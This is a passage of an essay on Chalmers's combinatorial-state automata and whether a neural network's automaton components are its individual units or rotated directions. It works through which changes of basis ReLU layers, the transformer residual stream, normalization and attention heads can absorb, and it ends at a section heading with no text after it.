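# Units, directions and the choice of automaton components in neural networks

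## Automata with parts, and two ways to describe a layer's activity

Functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, meaning what causes it, which other states it leads to and what behavior it produces. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury tends to cause and that in turn causes wincing and a wish for relief. Computational functionalism is the narrower thesis that these roles are computational. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, says computational functionalism is probably the dominant view among computer scientists and objects that writers often confuse it with functionalism.

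The philosopher David Chalmers works out one version in detail in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993). He defines a system's "causal topology" as the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of. Most properties depend on more than causal topology. For example, pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern as a stomach's tissues would not digest food. Chalmers argues that most mental properties depend only on causal topology. If replacing neurons with silicon chips of the same input-output behavior changed a person's experience, one could install a silicon copy of a circuit beside the original and switch back and forth between them. The person's experience would alternate, say between red and blue, but the person could never notice, because their causal topology would stay the same. Chalmers considers this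 absurd and concludes that systems with the same causal topology have the same experience.

If the argument works, anyone who wants to say which organization a given mind depends on must also say what the parts are. For a brain, Chalmers suggests the level of neurons or something coarser. Engineers can print out every number in an artificial neural network, but that doesn't settle which quantities are the parts. They can describe the same activity along different axes, and the choice of axes determines which quantities they list.

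### Why the automaton needs parts

An automaton is an abstract machine that consists of a set of states and rules for moving between them. A finite-state automaton (FSA) has a finite number of states, each a bare label with no internal structure. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that physical objects implement such automata far too easily. On his argument, a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 implements an automaton that alternates between states A and B. We can divide the seven minutes into seven stages, no two of which are physically alike, because outside influences on the rock keep changing. We can then define A as "stage 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B as "stage 2, 4 or 6", so that the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any FSA without inputs, so a rock would have a mind if implementing the right one were enough to have a mind.

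Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementation depends on what a system would do as well as what it did. The physical system has to follow every transition in the automaton's table, including any that would apply only on other runs, and has to do so reliably when its surroundings vary a little. Putnam's rock meets neither requirement.

Chalmers goes on to show that this reply is not enough. If the rock has a clock (a part that runs dependably through a sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it), it satisfies all the "would" conditions for every inputless FSA, because different dial settings supply spare sequences for the automaton states that the actual run misses. Inputs make the task only somewhat harder. A system with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs implements every FSA that has the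 same input-output behavior as the system. Chalmers's example is two machines that always output zero, one idly and the other after exhaustively testing whether its input is prime. With a dial and an input record, the idle machine implements the prime tester by the FSA standard.

He attributes the problem to FSA states having no internal structure. The state of a brain or a computer has many components that act on one another, and a single label for the whole state omits the components and their interactions.

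### The combinatorial-state automaton

The replacement is the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA). Its state is a vector, that is, an ordered list

S = (S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ).

Each position in the list is a component, and the finitely many values a component can take are its substates. Inputs and outputs may be lists too. Each component has its own update rule, which may depend on the whole state and the whole input:

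S′ᵢ = Fᵢ(S₁, …, Sₙ; I₁, …, Iₖ).

A physical system implements the CSA if its internal state can be divided into parts (s₁, …, sₙ), and a mapping f can take the states of each part to the substates of the matching component, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs, so that the following condition holds. For every transition (I, S) → (S′, O) in the automaton's table, if the system is in a state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this causes it to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output o with f(o) = O. Chalmers adds an independence condition on the division, which he meets by giving each component its own physical region.

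*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) uses a two-bit shift register to introduce automata. The register holds a left bit L and a right bit R. At each step, R takes the old value of L, and L takes the input.

| Current state (L, R) | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
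| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

As an FSA, the table relates four labels, which we could rename W, X, Y and Z without losing anything. Reading it as a CSA gives two rules, L′ = I and R′ = L. An implementation of the CSA needs two parts, each with two distinguishable conditions, and the parts must obey the rules in all eight combinations of state and input.

Dial-and-record systems are ruled out by the requirement to handle every combination of part states. If the left part is in the state one history would produce and the right part is in the state another history would produce, the pair must still follow the transition table. A system that only logs its inputs can meet this requirement only if every part also logs the past of every other part. With three parts, it then triples in size at each step and grows by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ after 100 steps. Chalmers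 concedes that such a system is logically possible and that his definition wrongly admits it, but it could not exist in practice. The requirement is also demanding for genuine systems, since a CSA with 1,000 components of ten substates each imposes at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ separate constraints on its transitions.

The extra strength makes a CSA depend on how its state is divided into components, as the register also shows. We can replace R with a new quantity D, which is 0 when the two bits agree and 1 when they differ. The pairs (L, D) and (L, R) carry the same information, since each determines the other. But the rules become L′ = I and D′ = "1 if I and L differ, otherwise 0", so the second component now depends directly on the input, which it did not in the original automaton. The two descriptions are therefore different CSAs, even though as FSAs they differ only in how they label the four states.

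This could be a reason to stop caring about components, and Hanson and Walker argue in that direction against integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a measure of how far a system's parts form a unified whole. They construct pairs of systems that differ only in the binary labels of their internal states, and find that the measure assigns consciousness to only one system in each pair. They conclude that no acceptable measure should be sensitive to such relabeling. If they are right, the choice between R and D cannot matter to a mind. For Chalmers it has to matter, at least sometimes, because a definition that allowed every relabeling would reduce to the FSA definition, and the idle machine would again count as a prime tester.

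### One vector, two bases

In a neural network, the analog of trading R for D is a change of axes. The activity of a layer at a given moment is a list of numbers, called its activity vector. A unit is one coordinate of that vector as engineers write and store the network. Suppose a layer has two units, and for some input the first has activity 3 and the second has activity 4. The vector is (3, 4), which can be drawn on graph paper as an arrow running 3 squares across and 4 up.

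A direction is a weighted combination of units, pictured as a line through the same space. The activity along the direction with weights (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The direction at right angles to it has weights (−0.8, 0.6), and the activity along that one is −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0. Together the two directions form a basis, a set of axes that gives every activity vector a unique list of coordinates. In the new basis, the same vector has coordinates (5, 0), so all the activity is in one coordinate instead of spread over both. The original coordinates can be recovered from the new ones, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

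The network's native axes are the basis with one axis per unit. Moving from the native axes to the new ones is a rotation, a change of basis that keeps all lengths and angles, so the arrow has length 5 in both. A rotation is written as a matrix O with OᵀO = 1, where 1 is the identity matrix. Mathematicians call this an orthogonal transformation, and "rotation" here includes mirror reflections, as their term does. Even a layer of two units has infinitely many rotated bases, one for each angle.

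In the mathematical description of a network, unit activities are real numbers, whereas a CSA component has finitely many substates. This mismatch is not serious, because a computer stores each activity to finite precision and Chalmers also allows an extension of the CSA with real-valued components.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat the components of a CSA as causal variables, quantities that an experimenter can set to see what follows. On their account, a system implements a computation if one can redefine the system's variables and then group them so that interventions on the system match interventions on the computation. Their main example is a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects exhibit the same relation, meaning that either both pairs match or neither does. The obvious method uses two intermediate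 variables, one per pair, each recording whether that pair matches. In an earlier study with Geiger as lead author, researchers looked for these variables among sets of units in a hidden layer and failed to find them, but they found both after rotating the layer's space.

That is a good reason to take rotated axes seriously. How far it applies is less clear, because that depends on which ways of redividing a layer's activity one permits. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a "suitable" class of these without specifying the class. They also recognize the danger that, under lax standards, a network would count as implementing too much.

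### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and then passes through a series of blocks, each containing an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each layer applies a matrix to the stream to get its input, computes something, and adds the result back. The stream itself does no processing, so at any depth it is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

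Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, that determines how much each earlier position contributes to the current one. The head then extracts a short vector (commonly 64 or 128 numbers) from each of those positions, takes the weighted average of these vectors, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

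The MLP layer handles each position separately. If x is the vector it receives, it computes

a = g(W_in x)

and adds W_out a to the stream, where W_in and W_out are matrices and g is an elementwise nonlinearity, a curved or kinked function that acts on each unit by itself. ReLU, a standard choice, replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others alone. The entries of a are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as there are coordinates in the stream.

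A normalization step rescales a layer's input vector to keep the numbers in a manageable range. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned weight and offset to each coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, also use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

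Neither of these papers on transformers mentions automata. To read a transformer as a CSA, one would treat the coordinates of its vectors at every layer and position as components, and the layer equations as update rules. That reading is an inference from their work, and it still requires a choice of axes. Writers on consciousness sometimes make this choice in passing. For example, *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) says of a CSA that the correct update must apply to each "bit" or "neuron", as though neurons were the obvious candidates.

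### Privileged bases

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute what they do, say a layer has a privileged basis when something about the architecture makes the basis directions special and so may encourage features to line up with them. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a picture. The 2021 paper on transformers already used the term, but this fuller definition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Its standard example of a cause is an activation function, like the g of the MLP layer, which acts on one unit at a time and so makes the units' axes different from all others. Word embeddings and the residual stream have no privileged basis in this sense, because one could re-express them along other axes, adjust the neighboring matrices to compensate,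 and get an identical model. *Toy Models of Superposition* usually reserves "neuron" for directions in a privileged basis.

They warn that a privileged basis "doesn't guarantee that features will be basis-aligned", and their small experiments support this. In one, they trained networks with five ReLU neurons to reproduce ten features of unequal importance, and varied how often the features were active. When each feature was active at least about half the time, every neuron served a single feature. As features became rarer, the neurons began to share them, and when features were active no more than about 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. The architecture, and therefore the privileged basis, was the same throughout. They doubt how much of the detail carries over from these tiny networks with artificial data, but they also report that neurons with one clean meaning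 seem to be rare in large language models.

The warning concerns features, which have to do with what a network represents, so it needs care when applied to CSA components, which have to do with what updates what. Chalmers keeps the two apart. He remarks that in connectionist systems (an older name for neural networks) the basic elements of the computation are simple units that may mean nothing individually, while meaning belongs to patterns across many of them. If so, a neuron that responds to an unintelligible mixture of features could still be a component, and a direction could fail to be one even if its meaning is clear.

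There are four answers to consider:

- The components are the individual units, since these are the separate parts that the network's operations act on.
- The components are whichever directions the computation itself picks out, and these may or may not coincide with units.
- Only structure that survives every rotation belongs in the specification, so no particular set of axes supplies the components.
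- Each admissible set of axes yields an automaton of its own, and a single network implements all of them at once.

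## Which changes of basis leave a transformer's computation unchanged

We can always describe a layer's activity along new axes, as when (3, 4) became (5, 0). In some parts of a transformer, we can also absorb the change of basis into the neighboring weights, so that the network itself computes and stores the new coordinates. It still performs the same operations in the same order and produces the same output for every input.

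If the weights can absorb a change of basis, the new coordinates follow update rules of the same form as the old ones, and there is no reason in the layer's operations to prefer either set as components. If the weights cannot absorb it, the new coordinates need rules of a different form, much as D in the shift register needed a rule that involved the input. These conclusions about components are inferences, because the research below is about training, compressing and comparing networks and establishes facts about weights, not automata.

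### MLP layers

An MLP layer computes W_out g(W_in x). Write h = W_in x for the activity just before the nonlinearity, and suppose an engineer replaces W_in with A W_in, where A is an invertible matrix, so that h becomes Ah. The second matrix can compensate only if there is some matrix B for which

g(Ah) = B g(h) for every h,

because W_out B⁻¹ then restores the old output. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices A meet this condition for several common nonlinearities. For ReLU, the answer is permutations of the units combined with positive rescalings, and nothing else.

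Reordering the units leaves the computation unchanged if the next matrix's columns are reordered to match. Rescaling works because ReLU(ch) = c ReLU(h) whenever c is positive. For example, doubling every weight leading into a unit and halving every weight leading out of it leaves the output the same. A negative factor would fail, since ReLU turns −2 into 0 but leaves 2 unchanged.

Rotating the activations before ReLU and rotating them back afterwards also changes the result. For h = (3, −1), ReLU gives (3, 0). A 45-degree rotation turns h into (2.83, 1.41). Both coordinates are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0).

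No matrix other than the reverse rotation can repair this either. The vectors (3, 0) and (3, 1) also have two positive coordinates after the rotation, so ReLU doesn't change them. ReLU doesn't change the original vectors either, so the repairing matrix would have to send both rotated vectors back to the originals. Only the reverse rotation does that, and it gives the wrong answer for (3, −1).

Godfrey and colleagues also show that one can recover the units' axes from the list of permitted matrices. These are exactly the matrices that map the set of positive half-axes onto itself. ReLU therefore gives the layer a privileged basis whose cause is the architecture, and the basis is fixed except for the order of the axes and the scale along each one. Neither exception makes trouble for a combinatorial-state automaton. A permutation reorders the components, and a rescaling renames the substates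 of one component at a time, which Chalmers's mapping from physical states to substates already allows. (Again, this is an inference from the mathematics.)

They also tested the result on a five-layer image classifier that was about 87% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They transformed the weights of one layer with either a random permitted matrix or a random rotation, and froze the network up to that point. They then trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data to see how much of the lost accuracy this would recover. The remaining accuracy loss was much smaller with the permitted matrices, as the theory predicts.

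Other elementwise functions permit slightly different sets of matrices:

| Function applied to each unit | Changes of basis that the next matrix can absorb |
|---|---|
| None (the unit's value passes through) | Every invertible matrix |
| ReLU, or leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them | Permutations with positive rescalings |
| Sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | Permutations only |
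| Gaussian, a symmetric bell curve | Permutations with sign flips |
| A power such as the square or cube | Permutations with any nonzero rescalings |

None of the nonlinear functions in the table admits a general rotation.

Many current language models use gated MLP layers. Such a layer multiplies the same input by two matrices, applies the nonlinearity to one of the results, and then multiplies the two together unit by unit. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that one can rescale each unit of the ungated branch and undo this in the following matrix, without changing the gate. Rotating the units would still change the computation, because the unit-by-unit multiplication also acts along the native axes. One can insert a rotation after the nonlinearity and cancel it in W_out, but *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing models at lower precision, points out that the weights cannot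 fully absorb it. W_in comes before the nonlinearity, so the model would have to apply the rotation as an extra step on every run.

### Nonlinearities that act on length

A layer can be nonlinear without applying a function to each unit separately. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, sets the usual elementwise tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, beside a version that acts only on the length of the vector:

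f(h) = tanh(‖h‖) × h/‖h‖.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the function f shortens the vector without changing its direction. The vector (3, −1) has length 3.16, and f turns it into (0.95, −0.32). Elementwise tanh turns it into (1.00, −0.76), which points in a different direction. The two functions agree on vectors that lie along an axis. Rotating the input of f by any angle rotates the output by the same angle, so f is equivariant under rotation, and the next matrix can absorb any rotation.

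Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, points out that any function that rescales a vector by an amount depending only on its length has this property. The individual neurons in such layers are only a choice of description. Bird shows this by rewriting the connections between two layers. Any weight matrix W can be factored as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are rotations and Λ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. If the layers on both sides use length-based nonlinearities, the neighboring weights can absorb R and Q, leaving only Λ between the layers. Each unit then connects to a single unit of the next layer instead of all of them, and the network still computes the same function. If we read the two versions as automata, which Bird does not do, their components have very different update rules, although each unit still depends on all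 the others through the length of the vector.

In Bird's experiments with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, training tended to produce discrete clusters of activity when the nonlinearity was elementwise and more spread-out activity when it depended on length. In a separate set of experiments, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) applied tanh along directions other than the native axes. After training, the activity lined up with those directions and showed no alignment with the units. So the architecture singles out whichever axes the nonlinearity acts along, which in ordinary networks are the units. The autoencoders were small and their data simple, and standard transformers use elementwise functions in their MLP layers. Still, the length-based functions are a useful comparison because a transformer applies very similar functions to its residual stream.

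### The residual stream

No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream itself, since layers read from it and write to it through matrices. Pick a rotation R and change the weights as follows:

- Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with W Rᵀ.
- Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with R W.

The embedding and any constant that a layer adds to the stream count as writes. The final matrix, which turns the stream into a score for each possible next token, counts as a read.

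The stream now starts out as Rx where it used to be x. A reading matrix gives W RᵀRx = Wx, because RᵀR is the identity, so the layer receives exactly the numbers that it received before. It therefore computes the same activity a, and writes R W a. The new content of the stream is

Rx + R W a = R(x + W a),

which is the rotated version of what it used to be. The same reasoning applies at every later layer, and the final read undoes the rotation. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this as a theorem and use it to make language models smaller.

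For example, suppose the stream holds x = (3, −1) and one row of a reading matrix is w = (2, 1). The value read is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives x = (2.83, 1.41) and w = (0.71, 2.12), and the value read is 0.71 × 2.83 + 2.12 × 1.41, which is again 5 up to rounding. The rotation failed with ReLU because the nonlinearity acted on the rotated coordinates one by one, which no operation does here.

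The same R must be used at every layer of the network. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, a paper on training algorithms, attribute this to the way each layer's output is added to the stream. The output has to be in the same basis as the stream, or the sum will mix unrelated coordinates. Changing basis between two layers would require a matrix in the path that carries the stream forward, and a standard transformer has none there.

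### What normalization allows

If the layers only read and wrote, R would not have to be a rotation, and any invertible matrix A would work, with A⁻¹ in place of Rᵀ. Elhage and colleagues introduce the idea with an arbitrary full-rank linear map, but they overlook the normalization step at the start of each layer.

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, which is the vector's length over a constant. Rotations preserve length, so normalizing a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating the normalized vector. Other linear maps generally do not preserve length. For example, doubling the first coordinate turns (3, −1), of length 3.16, into (6, −1), of length 6.08, but leaves (0, 1) unchanged. RMSNorm would then divide the first vector by nearly twice as much as before and the second by the same amount, and no fixed matrix can compensate for a factor that varies from input to input.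 *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that RMSNorm is invariant to rescaling of its input, so an overall change of scale is harmless. The only changes of basis that remain are rotations, with or without such rescaling.

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, which turns (3, −1) into (2, −2). This removes the part of the vector that lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason LayerNorm does not commute with every rotation. The restriction is slight, because rotations that keep the all-ones line in place still commute with the subtraction. In a stream with 1,000 coordinates, the other 999 dimensions can be rotated freely. The direction that LayerNorm removes weights all the units equally, so it is not itself a unit.

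Even this restriction can be removed. Ashkboos and colleagues build LayerNorm's subtraction of the average into the matrices that write to the stream, so the average is already zero before LayerNorm. The outputs stay the same because every layer reads the stream after normalization, which would have removed the average anyway. The researchers can then treat the network as one with RMSNorm and rotate the stream freely.

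Most models with RMSNorm also have gains, which are learned weights that multiply each coordinate and so act along the native axes. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains are kept as a separate list with one number per coordinate, a model with RMSNorm and unequal gains permits only permutations and sign flips of the coordinates. Under the same condition, a model with LayerNorm permits only permutations, plus a reversal of all the signs at once. Coordinate 17 of one RMSNorm model may therefore correspond to minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function.

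Sweeney examined five public models and found no pair of coordinates whose gains were the same at every normalization step. In numerical tests on seven models, permitted relabelings changed the output scores by at most about 0.0001. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed the scores by more than 100.

However, multiplying by a gain is a linear operation, and a reading matrix always follows it. An engineer can therefore merge the gains into that matrix, which is not possible with ReLU. Sweeney agrees that every rotation is available again after this merger. So the gains single out the native axes only if the multiplication counts as a separate step. For someone specifying an automaton, the axes of the residual stream would then depend on whether the list of states includes the vector between the gains and the matrix. That seems a weak reason to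 prefer the units, because merging the two steps changes neither the stream nor what the layers compute from it.

### Inside an attention head

An attention head multiplies the stream at one position by a query matrix and the stream at another position by a key matrix. The dot product of the two short vectors gives a score, which determines how much the first position attends to the second. If x and y are the normalized vectors at the two positions, the score is

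(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y,

up to a constant. Only the product W_Qᵀ W_K matters. One can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix U, multiply W_K by the transpose of U⁻¹, and get the same score for every pair of inputs. For example, one could double the first coordinate of all the queries and halve the first coordinate of all the keys. In this standard design nothing normalizes the queries and keys, and no nonlinearity acts on them before they meet, so the head's internal space permits far more than rotations.

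The vectors that a head averages have the same freedom. Transforming every vector before averaging is the same as transforming the average, so the output matrix can undo any invertible change. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists both freedoms and a third, reordering the heads. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem from earlier work that there are no others, except at exceptional settings of the weights.

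The theorem rules out mixing one head with another, because each head passes its own scores through a softmax, a nonlinear function that converts them into the attention pattern. The coordinates within a head's queries and keys can still be mixed without changing the computation. If components must be things that the operations treat separately, then a head's attention pattern would be a better candidate than any single coordinate of its queries or keys. This is again an inference, since the theorem covers only which weights give the same function.

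Most current models narrow the freedom of queries and keys, because of how they keep track of word order. Rotary position encoding groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs. It then turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. When a query at position m meets a key at position n, the score becomes

xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(m − n) W_K y,

where R(m − n) is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. This rotation now sits between the two matrices, so U and its inverse cancel only if U commutes with it at every distance.

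A rotation meets that condition only if it turns each pair of coordinates within its own two-dimensional plane, as *GaugeQuant* notes. Tran and colleagues derive the full set of permitted matrices, which also includes one scale factor for each plane. In a head with 128 internal dimensions, choosing U involves 128 × 128 = 16,384 free numbers without rotary encoding, but only 64 angles and 64 scale factors with it. The change of basis for the vectors that the head averages still has all 16,384 free numbers, because rotary encoding is not applied to those vectors. In models where several heads share one set of keys and values, those heads must also share a change of basis.

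Rotary encoding therefore singles out planes in the space of queries and keys but no axes within them, so neither individual units nor individual directions are a good fit. If we choose components by architecture alone, the natural component would be a pair of numbers treated as one quantity, a point in a plane. None of these papers proposes this, but it follows from the same reasoning that makes a ReLU neuron a component.

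### Rotating the weights of a trained model

All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round each coordinate in the native basis, so in principle a rotated model could behave differently. Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2023. They trained a transformer with a form of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector instead of a gain for each coordinate, so that the normalization did not depend on the axes. They then drew a random rotation and multiplied it into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream.

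The original model had a loss of about 3.02 nats on test data, where loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The rotated versions tended to do slightly worse, but the differences were much smaller than those between models trained from different random starting weights. The researchers concluded that the model was rotation-invariant, even with rounding.

Gong and colleagues checked the conditions one at a time on a transformer with about a million parameters and random weights, recording the largest change in its next-token predictions. With RMSNorm and one shared rotation, there was essentially no change. Switching to LayerNorm produced a very small change, as expected if only one direction causes trouble. Giving each matrix its own rotation had a clearly larger effect, which confirms that the matrices have to rotate together. Because the network was untrained, its gains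 were presumably still similar to one another, so the LayerNorm result is only weak evidence about trained models whose gains have not been absorbed. Compression methods such as *QuaRot* (2024) provide practical evidence for trained models whose gains have been absorbed, since these methods depend on rotating the models without changing their output.

*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) presents the theory, borrowing the physicists' term for a redundancy in a mathematical description. In a LessWrong post, Guda cites the paper for the claim that rotating the residual stream and the weights together should leave the function unchanged, but then writes that trained models do not work that way, and gives the 2023 study as evidence. This is wrong, because the study found the opposite when it rotated the weights.

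The mistake probably comes from its other main finding, that a few coordinates of the residual stream take extremely large values in ordinarily trained models. Training concentrates activity in those coordinates, which is compatible with the symmetry. A random rotation would spread the large values over many coordinates without changing the model's predictions. Good performance also doesn't seem to require any particular axes. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) built thirteen different fixed rotations into small language models before training, and the resulting models were equally good.

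## The view that the components are separate units

The symmetries of a transformer single out MLP neurons but not the coordinates of the residual stream. Chalmers's definition of implementation provides a more direct argument for units, which applies to both kinds of unit. He requires each component of a CSA to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and a computer normally stores each unit's activity as a separate number in memory. A rotated coordinate, such as 0.6 times one unit plus 0.8 times another, has no separate location in memory, so it would not qualify as a component.

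### Why components need separate regions

Chalmers requires that the physical differences that determine a component's substate all lie inside a limited region, and that different components have different regions. He calls this the easiest way to make the components independent and accepts that there are others, but he argues that some such condition is necessary. Without one, implementing a CSA would require no more than implementing the FSA we get by replacing each state vector with a single label.

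The shift register, with its rules L′ = I and R′ = L, illustrates the problem. A machine might have one moving part, a wheel that can rest in four positions and moves as follows.

| Position | Next position on input 0 | Next position on input 1 | Assigned values (L, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | W | Y | (0, 0) |
| X | W | Y | (0, 1) |
| Y | X | Z | (1, 0) |
| Z | X | Z | (1, 1) |

The wheel implements the register's FSA, because its positions behave exactly like the four labels. To make it implement the CSA as well, we define "L = 1" as "the wheel is at Y or Z" and "R = 1" as "the wheel is at X or Z". Suppose the wheel is at Y, so L = 1 and R = 0, and the input is 0. The wheel moves to X, which counts as L = 0 and R = 1. L takes the value of the input and R takes the old value of L, as the rules require. The other seven combinations of position and input also work. The wheel therefore satisfies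 the whole transition table, although it doesn't store two bits separately and no part of it passes a bit to another part.

We can do the same for any CSA, given a system that implements the corresponding FSA. We define each substate as the system being in one of the states whose vector has a particular value in a particular position. The idle machine with its dial and input record would then implement the prime tester as a CSA too.

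Requiring separate regions blocks this construction, since "at Y or Z" and "at X or Z" both describe the position of the whole wheel. It also excludes rotated coordinates. However, the collapse argument relies on much more freedom than a rotation gives, because it lets us group the system's total states in any way. For the wheel there are only three essentially different ways to do this, which pair L with R, L with D, or R with D, where D records whether L and R differ. With three two-valued components there are 840, and the number keeps growing very fast as components are added. A rotation can only form weighted sums that preserve lengths and angles, so one could forbid arbitrary groupings and still allow rotations. The argument therefore shows that some restriction is necessary, but not that the components must occupy separate regions.

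### Whether the requirement is too strict

Chalmers suspects that his stipulation may exclude genuine implementations. His example is virtual memory, where a computer keeps a variable's value wherever there is free space and finds it through a pointer, a stored record of the current address. The variable has no fixed region, but it seems wrong to deny that the computer implements a computation that includes the variable.

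He suggests either adopting a more flexible independence condition or defining implementation in two stages. In the two-stage version, the computer implements a more complicated CSA under the strict rule, with components for the memory cells and the pointers. This CSA must then bear a suitable relation to the one we were interested in. The relation would be purely mathematical, so it would raise no new questions about physics or causation.

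Neural networks need something like this even if their components are units. The software that runs a network commonly reuses memory, so a location that holds the value of a layer 5 neuron may hold the value of a layer 6 neuron a moment later, and the addresses can differ between runs. Read literally, the stipulation makes the memory cells the components, rather than the neurons whose values they store.

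A two-stage definition can admit the neurons, because "the number stored at address p" is a simple function of the hardware's state, but so is "0.6 times the number at address p plus 0.8 times the number at address q". If the definition allows every function, the collapse returns. If it allows only pointer lookups, it favors units, but physical separation cannot be the reason for favoring them, since the memory cells already met that requirement at the first stage. Chalmers leaves open which relations should count, and much of the disagreement over units and directions depends on which ones do.

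In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah objects that requiring spatial separation ties the definition too closely to physics. We would not accept a definition of computation that mentioned energy, and a rule about space is hard to generalize to systems described in other terms. Mallah also points out that, if quantum wavefunctions never collapse, a computer's parts could be spread over overlapping positions while its internal workings stayed much the same. It is implausible that the computer would stop computing for that reason.

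### Whether the definition is too permissive

By contrast, Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that the CSA is not a computational model in the usual sense. It doesn't represent algorithms clearly, and it can perform any computation in a single step, because an update rule may be any function of the whole state. Chalmers has not specified the restrictions needed to stop it from "computing" even uncomputable functions. Brown also suggests that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations much like those Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid. Brown (2004), in *Implementation and Indeterminacy*, had earlier complained that CSAs are too loosely related to physical implementations.

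Chalmers's 1996 paper already answers the point about uncomputable functions. It deals only with finite CSAs, which have no more computing power than FSAs because an FSA can simulate any of them. The paper also uses the CSA as a common format into which we can translate Turing machines, cellular automata and programs. A common format can be useful for stating what implementation requires even if it displays algorithms poorly.

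The disagreement over trivial implementations is direct. Chalmers holds that a CSA escapes Putnam's argument even without inputs, because its parts must interact in the right way. He needs this to be true because he uses inputless CSAs to explain how, on a computational view, a person who is blind, deaf and paralyzed could have a mind. He again defends this by arguing that a system that merely records everything would grow too fast to exist.

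That defense is weak for a small automaton that runs for a few steps, but much stronger for anything the size of a language model, because a system with 1,000 components would have to grow a thousandfold at every step. To exclude such systems in principle, Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or requiring the recorded states to be causally relevant, but he doesn't work out either idea.

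Mallah describes a false implementation that needs no growth. A scale holds several weights in separate spots, each twice as heavy as the one before, so the pointer's position shows exactly which weights are present. We can read the weights as the digits of a binary number and label each pointer position "prime" or "not prime" accordingly. The scale then appears to test for primes, and each of its components has its own region, but we did the testing ourselves when we assigned the labels.

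Mallah doesn't apply this example to neurons, but it is relevant to them because a neuron's input is also a weighted sum. If the weights gave every combination of inputs a different sum, we could make the neuron "compute" almost any function of those inputs by grouping its values into substates in a contrived enough way. So even if the components are units, we still need a rule about which groupings are allowed.

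Mallah replaces spatial separation with rules about information. One rule is that the physical state behind a component must not reveal more about the earlier values that determined it than the component's substate does. The pointer breaks this rule because its exact position reveals every weight. A pointer or a neuron with continuous values can still satisfy the rule if each substate covers a whole range of values, since we may then ignore the detail within the range. For a neuron, "zero" and "above zero" would be acceptable substates, while thousands of scattered intervals labeled "prime" would not.

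Mallah's other rule is that the physical variables behind one component must not reveal the values of other components at the same moment. Two rotated coordinates of the same two units break this rule, since anyone who knows the units' values can calculate both coordinates. If we took the rotated coordinates as the basic variables, the units would break it instead. Mallah avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the physical system comes with a fixed list of variables, such as the positions and velocities of its particles. For a computer, using that list would again favor whatever occupies its own piece of hardware, so the rule doesn't give an independent reason to prefer units.

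### Independent variation

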